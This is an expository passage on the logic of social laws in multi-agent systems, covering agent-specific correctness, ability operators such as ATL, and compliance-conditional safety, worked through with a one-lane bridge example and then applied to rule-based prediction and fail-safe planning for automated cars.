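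The original condition 2 is still useful because it also covers acceptable states that the agents reach by breaking the law, such as (W,B).

### Which agent is at fault

A single colour for each transition does not identify who broke the law. If both vehicles go in (W,W), the transition is red, but only vehicle 2 has broken law A. *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (Sergot, 2008) therefore distinguishes system norms, which express the designer's view of how the whole system should behave, from agent-specific norms, which guide an individual agent.

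*Deontic Interpreted Systems* (Lomuscio and Sergot, 2003) assigns the labels agent by agent. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information the agent has about the system. A global state combines the local states of all the agents with the state of their environment, such as messages in transit. The designer divides each agent's local states into green ones, in which the agent works correctly, and red ones, in which it is faulty. Every agent must have at least one green local state.

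Their operator O*ᵢ* expresses what holds whenever agent *i* is functioning correctly. To define it, let *G* be the set of global states and Green*ᵢ* the set of agent *i*'s green local states. Then:

O*ᵢ*φ is true if and only if φ is true in every state of *G* in which agent *i*'s local state belongs to Green*ᵢ*.

The definition does not mention the current state, so O*ᵢ*φ is true in every state or in none. Lomuscio and Sergot chose the symbol because the operator resembles the obligation operator of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, but they warn against reading it as "it is obligatory for agent *i* that φ".

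The states O*ᵢ* covers depend on *G*. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2004), in *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, generate *G* from the actions available to the agents, including faulty ones, so *G* is the full reachable set. O*ᵢ* therefore ranges over all physically reachable states in which agent *i* is correct, including any in which another agent has already broken a rule.

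We can apply this to the bridge by adding a mark to each vehicle's local state. The mark is green at the start and turns red for good when the vehicle takes an action that law A forbids. A state now consists of two positions and two marks, and 14 such states are physically reachable:

| Marks | Reachable positions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both green | (W,W), (B,W), (D,W), (D,B), (D,D) | 5 |
| Only vehicle 2 red | (W,B), (W,D), (B,D), (D,B), (D,D), (B,B) | 6 |
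| Only vehicle 1 red | none | 0 |
| Both red | (B,D), (D,D), (B,B) | 3 |

Vehicle 1 is never the only one at fault, because law A restricts it only in (W,B), where vehicle 2 has already broken the law.

O₁ ranges over the 11 states in which vehicle 1 is green. Vehicle 2 is red in six of these, and one of the six is a collision, so "O₁(no collision)" is false. O₂ ranges over five states, none of which is a collision, so "O₂(no collision)" is true. A collision at this bridge always involves a violation by vehicle 2, but vehicle 1 may have obeyed the law throughout.

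The positions that can be reached legally are exactly those that occur in states where both marks are green. This holds for any system with permanent marks of this kind, because every mark is green if and only if no agent has broken the law on the way. The positions alone are not enough to tell whether a path was lawful, because (D,D) occurs in three versions with different histories.

Lomuscio and Sergot list three simple ways to define correctness for a whole system: the environment is correct, at least one agent is correct, or all of them are. At the bridge, "at least one vehicle is correct" holds in 11 of the 14 states, including a collision. Only "both vehicles are correct" identifies the lawful histories. Lomuscio and Sergot suggest that the weaker definition could suit systems with redundant components, where it would guarantee that the system had not failed completely.

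### The bit transmission problem

The bit transmission problem is a standard example in the theory of distributed computing. A sender, S, must send one bit to a receiver, R, over a channel that may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. R does nothing until it receives the bit, then keeps sending acknowledgements.

If both follow this protocol, S can infer from an acknowledgement that the bit has arrived. In the model, an agent knows a fact if that fact is true in every reachable global state where the agent has its current local state. Suppose the bit is 0 and S has received an acknowledgement. In every reachable global state where S has this local state, R has received the bit and so knows its value. S therefore knows that R knows the bit.

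In *The bit transmission problem revisited*, Lomuscio and Sergot (2002) extended the problem to agents that may violate the protocol. Raimondi and Lomuscio used a program that handles sets of states symbolically to check two variants automatically, both with a faulty receiver.

In one variant, R may fail to acknowledge a bit. R's correct local states are ε (nothing received), 0 and 1. Its red states, (0,*f*) and (1,*f*), mean that R received the bit but at some point failed to acknowledge it. Suppose again that the bit is 0 and S has received an acknowledgement. As far as S can tell, R may be in 0 or (0,*f*), but R knows the bit in both. This fault may delay S, but S can still rely on any acknowledgement that arrives.

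In the other variant, R may send an acknowledgement before it has received anything. The model has another red state, (ε,*f*), for an R that has done this. After an acknowledgement, S cannot rule out that R is in (ε,*f*), where R does not know the bit. S therefore does not know that R knows the bit, even when R has behaved correctly.

S still has a guarantee if it assumes that R is functioning correctly. Lomuscio and Sergot define a separate operator for knowledge under such an assumption. It covers only the global states that look the same to S and in which R is green. This removes (ε,*f*), and R knows the bit in all the remaining states. Raimondi and Lomuscio's program confirmed that the property holds in both variants under this assumption, while without it the property holds only in the variant with missing acknowledgements. "Knowledge" under this assumption can be false, because S will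 wrongly conclude that the bit has arrived if R sent a premature acknowledgement. It resembles Moses and Tennenholtz's social belief, except that S assumes only that R is correct, not that the whole system is in a legally reachable state.

### How a state can record the past

The letter *f* in R's local state records part of R's history. Suppose R has received 0 and wrongly stays silent. Without the *f*, its local state would be 0 both before and after the omission, so no label on that state could show the error. With the *f*, R moves from 0 to (0,*f*), and the red label on the new state means that R broke the protocol at some point. The permanent marks at the bridge work the same way.

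A green label means something weaker if an agent can return to green after a violation. Lomuscio and Sergot also consider an error-correcting protocol for the variant with missing acknowledgements, in which R returns from a red state to a green one by sending the acknowledgement it had omitted. Green then means that R has no uncorrected fault, although it may have broken the protocol earlier. With the same change at the bridge, green marks would no longer imply that a state is legally reachable. If vehicle 2's mark turned green again once the vehicle was across, both marks could be green in (W,D), which no lawful path reaches.

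Knobbout and colleagues build this kind of forgiveness into the norm. In their example, being in a railway station is a violation until the traveller buys a subscription. The norm splits each of the model's two original states, outside the station and inside it, into an active copy for travellers who have not yet bought a subscription and a repaired copy for those who have. Two travellers in the same station can therefore have different labels because of what they did earlier. But a traveller who enters first and buys a subscription afterwards reaches the same repaired state as one who bought it in advance, so the final state does not show which of them broke the norm.

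Designers have to decide which parts of the past to record in the state, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of added variables. In Sergot's model of an auction, bidders can withdraw their latest bid, so the state has to include the previous bid and who made it. A rule that allowed three invalid bids but not a fourth would also require a count of each bidder's invalid bids.

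## What agents can guarantee with and without a law

Under law A, which gives vehicle 1 priority at the bridge, the vehicles can lawfully reach (D,D), where both have crossed. But vehicle 2 cannot guarantee that it will cross, because every lawful path to (D,D) requires vehicle 1 to move twice, and law A lets vehicle 1 stay where it is forever.

A state is reachable if some combination of everyone's choices leads to it. An agent with its own goal usually needs to guarantee a result. It can do so if it has a strategy that brings the result about whatever the other agents do, within stated limits on them. A set of agents can guarantee a result if each member has a strategy and together these strategies bring it about under the same conditions.

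### Two operators

Moses and Tennenholtz define one operator for guarantees without a law and another for guarantees under one:

- p-reachable(*T*, φ) is true in a state if the agents in the set *T* have a joint plan that is certain to attain φ when every agent, inside or outside *T*, may take any physically possible action.
- s-reachable(*T*, φ) is true in a state if the agents in *T* have a joint plan, made up only of lawful actions, that is certain to attain φ as long as all the other agents obey the law.

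The letters stand for "physical" and "social". The names are misleading because neither operator describes membership in the full or legally reachable set. At the bridge, (D,D) is physically reachable from (W,W), yet p-reachable({vehicle 2}, both across) is false there.

When *T* contains every agent, the agents can guarantee exactly the outcomes that some path leads to, because nobody is left to interfere. This holds at least in a system like the bridge, where the agents see the whole state and their actions alone determine the next one. If *T* is empty, the operators describe what happens whatever the agents do. Adding an agent to *T* never destroys a guarantee, because the old members' plans still work whichever available plan the new member follows.

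Without a law, neither vehicle can guarantee at (W,W) that it will cross. Suppose vehicle 2 drives onto the bridge at the first step and stays there. If vehicle 1 also goes at that step, they collide. If it stays, the bridge is then occupied and it can only wait or crash. Vehicle 1 can block vehicle 2 in the same way. Once vehicle 1 is on the bridge and vehicle 2 is still waiting, at (B,W), vehicle 1 can guarantee that it crosses even without a law, because going takes it to D whatever vehicle 2 does.

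Under law A, vehicle 1 can guarantee from the start that it will get across. It goes at the first step, while vehicle 2 must stay, then goes again and is across after two steps. Law A reduces the reachable states from nine to five and gives vehicle 1 a guarantee it does not have without the law.

### Why a prohibition can add an ability

Let *S* be the set of joint strategies open to the agents in *T*, and let *R* be the set of joint strategies open to everyone else. The agents in *T* can guarantee φ if

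there is an *s* in *S* such that, for every *r* in *R*, φ comes about when the agents follow *s* and *r*.

Enlarging *S* can only help the agents in *T*, because it gives them more strategies to choose from. Shrinking *R* can also only help them, because their strategy must withstand fewer responses. *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Knobbout and Dastani, 2012) establishes both facts for a range of assumptions about who obeys which norms. A social law usually shrinks both *S* and *R*, so it may increase or reduce what the agents in *T* can guarantee, whereas it can only remove states from the legally reachable set.

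Moses and Tennenholtz call this the dual role of a social law. They show it most compactly in a game where each of *n* agents chooses a single strategy from the same set *S*. For each acceptable goal *g*, a number *u*<sub>*g*</sub> between 0 and 1 measures how well an agent with that goal does. The designer must find a set *S*′ of permitted strategies, contained in *S*, that meets a chosen standard ε:

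For every acceptable goal *g* there is an *s* in *S*′ such that *u*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, σ) ≥ ε for every σ in (*S*′)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

The definition uses *S*′ for both the agent's own options and the options of the others. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor can each keep to their own left or right. They pass safely if they make the same choice and bump into each other otherwise. Neither can guarantee avoiding a bump if the law permits both choices, but both can if it permits only "right". If walkers may also want to stop at a door on their left or a door on their right, no law satisfies the definition, because permitting only one side puts the opposite door out of reach and permitting both brings back the risk of a bump.

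What an agent can guarantee also depends on whom a norm addresses. In Knobbout and Dastani's example, two trains stand at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for only one. Each can wait or go, and they crash if both go at once. One norm forbids the pair to enter together. Another forbids the second train to wait at the start. If the second train obeys its own norm, the first can guarantee that both get through by waiting for the second to go and then going itself. The second train has no such guarantee even if it obeys, because it must go at once and the first train may go at the same moment. The norm against entering together doesn't protect the second train, which cannot control whether the pair breaks that norm. Knobbout and Dastani call norms "self-supporting" if individual agents can control whether they are violated. Law A addresses each prohibition to a single vehicle, so each vehicle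 can always avoid breaking the law itself.

### Law B

Law B keeps the rules of law A and adds one:

- Vehicle 1 must go whenever law A allows it to go and it has not yet crossed.

Vehicle 1 therefore must not stay in (W,W), (B,W), (W,D) or (B,D). In (W,B) it must still wait, because law A forbids driving onto an occupied bridge.

If both vehicles comply, the system moves from (W,W) to (B,W) and then to (D,W), where vehicle 2 may go or stay. Vehicle 2 can now guarantee crossing by waiting two steps and then going twice. The five legally reachable states are the same as under law A.

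The two laws differ by four arrows, each leading from a state back to itself. Deleting them cannot change which states are reachable, but keeping them allows a vehicle to wait forever. The table compares the three situations at (W,W), assuming that both vehicles obey any law in force.

| At (W,W) | No law | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable states | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Vehicle 1 can guarantee that it crosses | no | yes | yes |
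| Vehicle 2 can guarantee that it crosses | no | no | yes |
| Vehicle 1 can stop vehicle 2 from crossing | yes | yes | no |
| Vehicle 2 can stop vehicle 1 from crossing | yes | no | no |
| Vehicle 1 can stay at W for ever | yes | yes | no |

A designer who looked only at the reachable states could not tell law A from law B. A smaller set of reachable states does not necessarily mean a better law, since a ban on all movement leaves only (W,W).

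Vehicle 2 gains its new ability because vehicle 1 can no longer remain at W. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which goals the designer wants to protect. Moses and Tennenholtz regard some goals as antisocial, such as hurting another agent or getting on a bus without queueing. A law that makes people queue removes the ability to board without queueing and gives weaker or more polite passengers fair service.

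The guarantees in the table assume that both vehicles obey the law. Knobbout and Dastani's logic can relax this assumption for one vehicle at a time. Under law A, vehicle 1 keeps its guarantee if it is free to break the law, but loses it if vehicle 2 has that freedom instead. Under law B, if vehicle 2 is free to break the law and vehicle 1 obeys, vehicle 2 can cross in three steps instead of four. It waits for one step, then drives onto the bridge at the second, just as vehicle 1 is obliged to leave. If vehicle 1 doesn't move at the second step, they collide.

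### When a law makes a social system

Moses and Tennenholtz reserve the term "social system" for a normative system that meets two conditions. The designer first chooses a set of acceptable states and a set of acceptable goals. Then:

1. Every legally reachable state must be acceptable.
2. In every legally reachable state, an agent whose current goal is acceptable must have a lawful plan that attains the goal as long as all the other agents obey the law.

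Both conditions can be written with s-reachable. In every legally reachable state, s-reachable(*T*, unacceptable) must be false for every set of agents *T*, and s-reachable({*i*}, *g*) must be true for every agent *i* with an acceptable current goal *g*. The first condition limits what all the agents together can bring about, and the second requires that each agent can reach its goal whatever the others do, as long as they obey the law.

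In the bridge example, suppose that every state except (B,B) is acceptable and that each vehicle's goal is to cross. Law A meets the first condition but fails the second, because vehicle 2 cannot guarantee that it will cross from (W,W) or (B,W). Law B meets both conditions. In each of its five legally reachable states, a vehicle that has not yet crossed can guarantee that it will.

The second condition considers one agent at a time, but it implies that all the agents can succeed together. If each follows its own lawful plan, they are all obeying the law, so every plan works. Therefore, no law can meet the condition if two agents in the same legally reachable state have acceptable goals that exclude each other, such as being the first to cross. The designer has to give up one of the goals. In Moses and Tennenholtz's example of a birthday cake, a social system may stop an agent from eating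 the whole cake but must let anyone who wants a piece have one.

Neither condition applies to states that the agents can reach only by breaking the law. If vehicle 2 goes first and the system enters (W,B), law B requires vehicle 1 to wait and lets vehicle 2 stay on the bridge forever. Vehicle 1 then has no guarantee of crossing, even if both vehicles obey the law from then on. Law B still counts as a social system because (W,B) is not legally reachable.

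The conditions can tell a designer what a law must contain. Suppose that Alice has an acceptable goal on the far side of a door and can get there only if Bob opens it. The second condition then requires the law to order Bob to open the door, much as law B orders vehicle 1 to clear the bridge. Moses and Tennenholtz define a general duty to help in the same way. A law obliges the agents in a set *H* to help agent *i* attain ψ in circumstances φ if the following holds in every state:

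If φ is true and s-reachable(*H* ∪ {*i*}, ψ) is true, then s-reachable({*i*}, ψ) is true.

For example, φ could be that *i*'s house is on fire and ψ that the fire is out. If *i* and the neighbours could put the fire out together, *i* must be able to count on the fire being put out, which is possible only if the law requires the neighbours to help.

Another of their results is that no social system can permit an action in a legally reachable state if that action would make it impossible to reach an acceptable state, even with every agent cooperating. This result does not settle who should give way at the bridge, because in (W,W) either vehicle can go safely if the other stays.

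### Ability in alternating-time temporal logic

Researchers now usually express guarantees in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), introduced in 1997 for systems that behave like games. ATL extends an older logic, CTL, whose formulas describe what happens on all paths or on some path. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge write in *Social Laws in Alternating Time* that ATL's main novelty is that it can describe the powers of a system's components.

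The central formula is ⟨⟨*T*⟩⟩ψ, which means that the agents in *T* have strategies that make ψ true on every path the others can bring about. The condition ψ specifies when φ is true. Xφ means that φ is true in the next state, Fφ that it is true now or later, and Gφ that it is true now and always. Knobbout and Dastani explain the central formula as a game between two players. At each step, the first player chooses actions for the agents in *T*. The second player sees this choice before choosing actions for everyone else, so the first player's success cannot depend on a lucky guess. The formula is true if the first player can make ψ true whatever the second player does.

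This language can express both kinds of reachability question. "Some path leads to φ" is ⟨⟨all agents⟩⟩Fφ, and "no reachable state is bad" is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(not bad), where ∅ is the empty set of agents. Other formulas name some but not all of the agents, such as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F(vehicle 1 across), which is false at (W,W) without a law.

If *T* can guarantee a result, the other agents cannot guarantee the opposite. The converse can fail when agents choose simultaneously. Without a law, vehicle 1 cannot guarantee at (W,W) that exactly one vehicle will be on the bridge after the next step, because vehicle 2 might make the same choice. Vehicle 2 cannot prevent that outcome either, because vehicle 1 might make the opposite choice. Law A removes this uncertainty by fixing vehicle 2's choice.

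Van der Hoek and colleagues define a law by listing, for each agent and action, the states in which the agent may not take that action. They then delete every transition that involves a forbidden action and evaluate ATL formulas in the remaining system, so ⟨⟨*T*⟩⟩ covers only lawful strategies for *T* and lawful responses from the others, as s-reachable does. The designer's objective is a formula φ, and the law is effective if ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ is true in the remaining system, which means that φ always holds if everyone complies.

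Since φ can itself contain ⟨⟨*T*⟩⟩, the objective can require abilities as well as rule out bad states. For the bridge, a designer could choose:

no collision, and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F(vehicle 1 across), and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F(vehicle 2 across).

Only law B is effective for this objective, but both laws would be effective if the objective were only "no collision". Effectiveness therefore depends on the objective. An objective that lists the acceptable goals in this way covers both of Moses and Tennenholtz's conditions.

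In *On obligations and normative ability*, Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005) study normative ability, which is what agents can bring about under a system of norms. They treat a law as a set of permissible actions, as do van der Hoek and colleagues. Galimullin and Kuijer instead attach a condition to each restricted action, and the condition can be any ATL formula. A law can therefore make permission depend on ability, for example by letting one agent act only where another can still guarantee its goal. Their operator ⟨⟨*N* : *T*⟩⟩ names the law *N* inside the formula, so one formula can compare several laws. At (W,W), ⟨⟨law A : 2⟩⟩F(vehicle 2 across) is false, while ⟨⟨law B : 2⟩⟩F(vehicle 2 across) is true.

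### Granting actions

A social law can only remove options, and sometimes no such law is enough. Galimullin and colleagues describe two robots that carry a heavy oxygen tank for Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The tank can be in one of three places arranged in a circle: the salon, the balcony or Bob's room. It moves only when both robots push in the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 can only go left. From the salon, going left leads first to the balcony and then to Bob's room. The balcony is warm, and the robots should not expose the tank to heat.

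Every route open to the robots passes through the balcony. A law forbidding robot 1 to go left before they reach Bob's room would protect the tank, but the robots could then never push in the same direction, so Bob would not get his oxygen. The designer must also give robot 2 the ability to go right. With both changes, the robots can take the tank straight from the salon to Bob's room, and nothing they do can bring it to the balcony first.

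*I Would If I Could* presents ATL-D, which extends ATL with updates that grant an action to certain agents, or remove it from them, in every state where a given formula is true. Galimullin and colleagues prove that removals can reproduce the laws of van der Hoek and colleagues in any finite system. The designer must first give each state its own label, because those laws can treat two states differently even if no formula distinguishes them. Removals can also reproduce Galimullin and Kuijer's basic laws, without extra labels.

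Grants and removals cannot replace each other. Suppose agent 1 has actions a and b, both of which leave it where it is. Agent 2 has only a, which also leaves it where it is, but b would take it to a new state. Before b is granted to agent 2, neither agent can go anywhere, and no ATL formula or formula about removals distinguishes their situations. Once both agents have b, only agent 2 can move. A grant can therefore enlarge the full reachable set, which a social law cannot do.

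Granting an agent an ability also changes what other agents can guarantee. If vehicle 2 at the bridge were physically unable to leave W, vehicle 1 could guarantee crossing without any law. Giving vehicle 2 the ability to leave would remove that guarantee, even if vehicle 2 never left.

Agents must also know enough to choose the right action. In a second version of the oxygen example, robot 1 can recognise Bob's room by its strong Wi-Fi signal but cannot tell the salon from the balcony. Robot 2 has a temperature sensor, so it recognises the balcony but cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. Suppose the robots are in the salon and robot 2 gains the ability to go right everywhere. They still cannot guarantee reaching Bob's room in one step, because robot 1 does not know whether it is in the salon and should go right, or on the balcony and should go left.

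If the designer grants the action only outside Bob's room, robot 2 can infer from having it that it must be in the salon, because agents in this model know which actions they have. Robot 1 is still uncertain. If the designer grants the action only in the salon and also informs robot 1 of this condition, both robots know where they are and can reach Bob's room in one step. Removing an action can inform an agent in the same way, so a prohibition that applies only in certain states may give an agent the knowledge it needs to carry out a plan.

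## Safety properties that depend on compliance

Deleting the forbidden transitions from a graph makes some statements about the system true and others false. At the bridge, "the vehicles never collide" is false when the vehicles can make any physically possible move, but true when both obey law A. The law also makes "vehicle 2 might be the first to cross" false, although it is true without the law. A designer who has checked a statement on one graph therefore needs to know whether the result also holds on the other.

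### Which properties carry over

The answer depends on whether the statement is about all paths or only some. Computation tree logic (CTL) makes this explicit by starting every statement about the future with A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). The next letter is X, F or G, which mean the same as in ATL, or U, which means "until". For example, AG(no collision) means no path ever leads to a collision, and EF(both across) means at least one path gets both vehicles across.

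Ågotnes and colleagues single out universal formulas, which use A but never E, and existential formulas, which use E but never A. Both may contain "and" and "or", but "not" may apply only to plain facts about a state, such as "vehicle 1 is across". Without this restriction, a universal formula could use "not on all paths" to make a claim about some path.

Suppose that two systems have the same states, with the same facts true in each, and that every transition of the smaller system also belongs to the larger one. Then, for any state *s*:

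- A universal formula that is true at *s* in the larger system is also true at *s* in the smaller one.
- An existential formula that is true at *s* in the smaller system is also true at *s* in the larger one.

The proof uses the fact that every path in the smaller system is also a path in the larger one. Plain facts are the same in both systems, and "and" and "or" carry over whenever their parts do. Suppose φ is a universal formula already known to carry over, and AGφ is true at *s* in the larger system. Then φ is true there in every state on every path from *s*. These include all the paths from *s* in the smaller system, and φ remains true in each of their states, so AGφ is true there too. The same argument works for AX and AU. For an existential formula such as EFφ, the path that makes it true in the smaller system also exists in the larger one, and φ is still true at the same state on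 that path. By induction from plain facts, the result holds for every formula of either kind.

A safety property that holds under a social law can fail on the full graph, and a state that is reachable on the full graph can be unreachable under the law. For example, AG(no collision) is true under law A but false on the full graph, while EF(vehicle 2 across and vehicle 1 waiting) is true on the full graph but false under law A.

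A law can turn a formula that mixes A and E from false to true or from true to false. AG EF(both across) means that, wherever the system goes, both vehicles could still get across. This is false on the full graph, because nothing leads out of a collision, but true under law A. The property "whenever both vehicles are waiting, vehicle 2 might be on the bridge after the next step" is true on the full graph but false under law A. ATL's guarantees combine "some strategy" with "all paths" in a similar way, so a law can make some of them hold and others fail.

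Universal formulas also include liveness properties. AF(vehicle 1 across) is false on the full graph and under law A, but true under law B, which requires vehicle 1 to go. A law could also make such a formula vacuously true by leaving some state without a successor. CTL considers only infinite paths, so no path would start at that state and every "on all paths" statement would be true there, including the statement that vehicle 1 eventually crosses. Requiring every state to have a lawful successor rules this out.

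### Conditional and unconditional safety

If a designer proves AG(no bad state) on the full graph, the formula holds under every law, whether or not the agents obey that law. The designer can therefore add, change or repeal laws without repeating the proof. The proof does assume that the full graph includes everything the agents can physically do. If a vehicle at the bridge turned out to be able to reverse, the designer would have to redo the proof.

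A proof on the lawful graph establishes only a conditional claim: if every agent complies at every step, no bad state occurs. The condition is easy to lose, because the formula AG(no collision) looks the same whichever graph the designer checked. One remedy is to return to the full graph and put the condition into the property. With the permanent red and green marks for violations of law A, the claim becomes:

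AG(if both marks are green, there is no collision).

This is true of everything the vehicles can physically do. It also prompts the designer to look for a weaker condition. Here "if vehicle 2's mark is green" is enough, because every collision at this bridge involves a violation by vehicle 2.

Another remedy is to name the law inside the operator. *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) introduced normative temporal logic, which generalises CTL by replacing A and E with O<sub>η</sub> ("obligatory") and P<sub>η</sub> ("permitted"), where η names the law that applies. O<sub>η</sub>Gφ means that φ always holds on every path that complies with η, and P<sub>η</sub>Gφ means that φ always holds on at least one such path. If η forbids nothing, O<sub>η</sub> and P<sub>η</sub> mean the same as A and E.

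"Obligatory" here covers whatever is true on all lawful paths, including facts that no agent could change. Since every state has a lawful successor, anything obligatory is also permitted. Unlike Lomuscio and Sergot's O*ᵢ*, O<sub>η</sub> follows paths from the current state, so the truth of a formula containing it can vary from state to state.

Because the law is part of the formula, a designer can combine different assumptions about conduct. Under both law A and the weakened version that lets vehicle 1 drive onto an occupied bridge, O<sub>η</sub>G(no collision) is true at the start. The following formula tells them apart, with ∅ standing for the law that forbids nothing:

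O<sub>∅</sub>G(if the vehicles have not collided, then O<sub>η</sub>G(no collision)).

The formula means that in every physically reachable state without a collision, compliance from then on is enough to prevent one. This is true for law A but false for the weakened law, which allows a collision once vehicle 2 has unlawfully gone first. The formula still assumes that violations stop, but no longer assumes that none have occurred.

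### When every physical possibility counts as a threat

Unconditional safety is the better guarantee where a designer can get it, but requiring it can leave an agent with nothing useful to do. Without a law, at the start each vehicle can rule out a collision only by waiting, and if both keep waiting, neither crosses.

Waiting is safe at the bridge, but it may not be on a road. Koschi and Althoff (2020) point out in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* that absolute safety is impossible in traffic, because another driver can always crash into the back of an automated car. If a planner accepted only actions that are safe against everything other drivers could physically do, it would often reject every action, including braking and standing still. It would then have no basis for preferring careful driving to reckless driving.

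Koschi and Althoff aim instead for "legal safety", which requires that the automated car never cause an accident. They define acceptable behaviour by other road users, mostly from the international convention on road traffic, and require the car to be safe against all of it. If all road users met this standard, there would be no collisions. Critics object that nobody can restrict how others behave, but Koschi and Althoff reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none.

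That is a fair defence of conditional safety, but legal safety is a weaker guarantee for passengers than "no collision". It concerns who is to blame for a crash, which does not change the passengers' injuries.

### The room gained by assuming a speed limit

The effect of a single rule is easy to calculate. Suppose an automated car is planning to turn across the path of an oncoming car and would clear the crossing point 3 s from now. The oncoming car is 45 m from that point, is travelling at 10 m/s, and can accelerate at 5 m/s².

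If the oncoming driver accelerates the whole time, the car covers 10 × 3 + ½ × 5 × 3² = 52.5 m. If the driver keeps to a limit of 15 m/s, the car reaches that speed after 1 s and 12.5 m, then covers another 30 m in the remaining 2 s, for a total of 42.5 m. The table also includes a case in which the planner allows for speeds up to 20% above the limit.

| Top speed assumed for the oncoming car | Farthest it can travel in 3 s | Is the turn safe? |
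|---|---|---|
| no limit | 52.5 m | no |
| 18 m/s (limit plus 20%) | 47.6 m | no |
| 15 m/s (the limit) | 42.5 m | yes |

A planner that assumes the other driver obeys the speed limit gains 10 m of room, enough to make the turn, but its safety guarantee no longer holds if that driver speeds. A driver who keeps accelerating reaches the crossing point after about 2.7 s, while the automated car is still in the way. Allowing for speeds up to 20% over the limit reduces the extra room by roughly half and keeps the guarantee for any driver who stays below 18 m/s.

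The rule matters more the further ahead the planner looks. After the first second, the gap between the two distances is 2.5(*t* − 1)² metres, where *t* is the time in seconds, so it reaches 10 m after 3 s and 40 m after 5 s. Without the limit, a planner looking 5 s ahead would have to treat 112.5 m of road as possibly occupied, compared with 72.5 m under the limit.

### Computing the space that other road users may occupy

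Koschi and Althoff do this calculation in two dimensions with many more rules. The physical constraints include maximum acceleration, engine power and turning radius. The legal constraints forbid a vehicle to speed, reverse, leave the road, use a lane meant for the opposite direction, ignore another vehicle's right of way, or get too close to the automated car when following it or merging in front of it. The user can adjust or switch off each constraint. By default, the speed constraint includes the 20% margin from the table.

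A single exact model with all these constraints would be hard to compute. Koschi and Althoff use several simple models instead, each of which respects only some of the constraints:

- One treats the other vehicle as a point that can accelerate equally in any direction. After *t* seconds, its possible positions fill a disc of radius ½*at*², where *a* is the maximum acceleration. The centre of the disc is the place the vehicle would reach at constant velocity. For the oncoming car, the disc extends from 7.5 m to 52.5 m ahead of its starting point.
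- Another follows the shortest path through each series of lanes that the vehicle might take, and applies the speed limit and the ban on reversing. With a strict limit, this narrows the stretch to between 10 m, where the car would stop if it braked hard, and 42.5 m.
- Others remove areas that the vehicle cannot enter because of its turning circle, or may not enter because of priority or the required distance from the automated car.

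The prediction is the area where all the models overlap. Each model includes every movement that is both possible and lawful, so the overlap does too. Leaving out a rule can only enlarge the predicted area. This leaves the automated car less room, but by the same reasoning as in the theorem, a plan that avoids the larger area also avoids the smaller one. Koschi and Althoff can therefore omit rules that are hard to formalize without weakening the guarantee.

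The program computes the area for whole time intervals as well as single moments, so it accounts for possible collisions in the middle of a step, which the bridge model could miss. To account for hidden traffic, it places imaginary vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at the edge of what the automated car's sensors can detect. An imaginary moving vehicle may have any speed from zero to the assumed maximum. The prediction does not cover drivers, hidden or visible, who exceed that maximum.

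### When another driver breaks a rule

At every planning cycle, the program checks each road user's behaviour against its assumptions about that road user. If a car exceeds a numerical limit, the program raises the limit for that car to the observed value plus a margin. For example, a car doing 20 m/s on a road with a limit of 15 m/s is travelling at 1.33 times the limit. The program adds a margin of 0.1 to this ratio and from then on assumes that the car's top speed is 21.5 m/s.

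If a car breaks a yes-or-no rule, the program stops assuming that rule, which can undo other assumptions too. The models for speed limits, priority, turning and safe distance all assume that the vehicle is on the road, so once a car leaves the road, only the disc remains. According to its web page, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, an earlier prediction tool by Koschi and Althoff, also drops assumptions for each road user separately, so one driver's speeding does not remove the assumptions about other drivers.

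These corrections come only after the violation. In the turning example, a planner that assumes a strict limit cannot detect speeding until the oncoming car passes 15 m/s, after 1 s. By then the oncoming car is about 1.7 s from the crossing point, and the automated car has already begun its turn. A larger prediction helps only if the automated car can still stop short of the crossing point or clear it in time.

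Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes a method that ensures an automated car always has an escape plan. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable route based on what other drivers will most likely do. A separate program then checks the route against everything those drivers may lawfully do. It keeps the safe part of the route and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, that leads to a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. The car follows a new plan only if the program finds such a manoeuvre. Otherwise it continues with the previous plan, including its fail-safe manoeuvre.

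The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If it has a verified plan in one cycle, in the next it either verifies a new plan or continues with the old one, so it always has a verified plan to follow. But the old plan remains safe only if other road users stay within the area that the program predicted when it verified the plan. A driver who breaks a rule can leave that area, and then both plans may fail. Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a mode that reduces the harm once a collision has become unavoidable.

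Pek and Althoff criticise a rival approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, which they may not. The same objection applies to their own method, but less strongly because their prediction adapts to drivers who misbehave.

### Tests on test tracks and in traffic

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and wove from side to side, and placed a foam model of a car in its lane. The fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the car in front of the model. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in from about 45 m away and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the car changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian. The car remained safe in every experiment. Pek's dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous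 Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), reports the same result with planners that actively ignored other road users.

The researchers chose how the foam models and simulated vehicles behaved, so these experiments tested the planning method more than the assumption that drivers obey the law. Better evidence on that assumption comes from four drives in ordinary afternoon traffic on 13 March 2019, along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. Koschi and Althoff ran their prediction program in the car during the drives but computed the safe routes afterwards, because they did not yet have permission to let the system steer on public roads.

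The program detected 90,779 moving motor vehicles. It had to assume a top speed of more than 1.2 times the limit for 0.21% of them, drop the ban on reversing for 2.01%, and drop its assumptions about lanes or the road for 2.27%. Of 4,770 cyclists, 31.07% were not where the program assumed cyclists would be.

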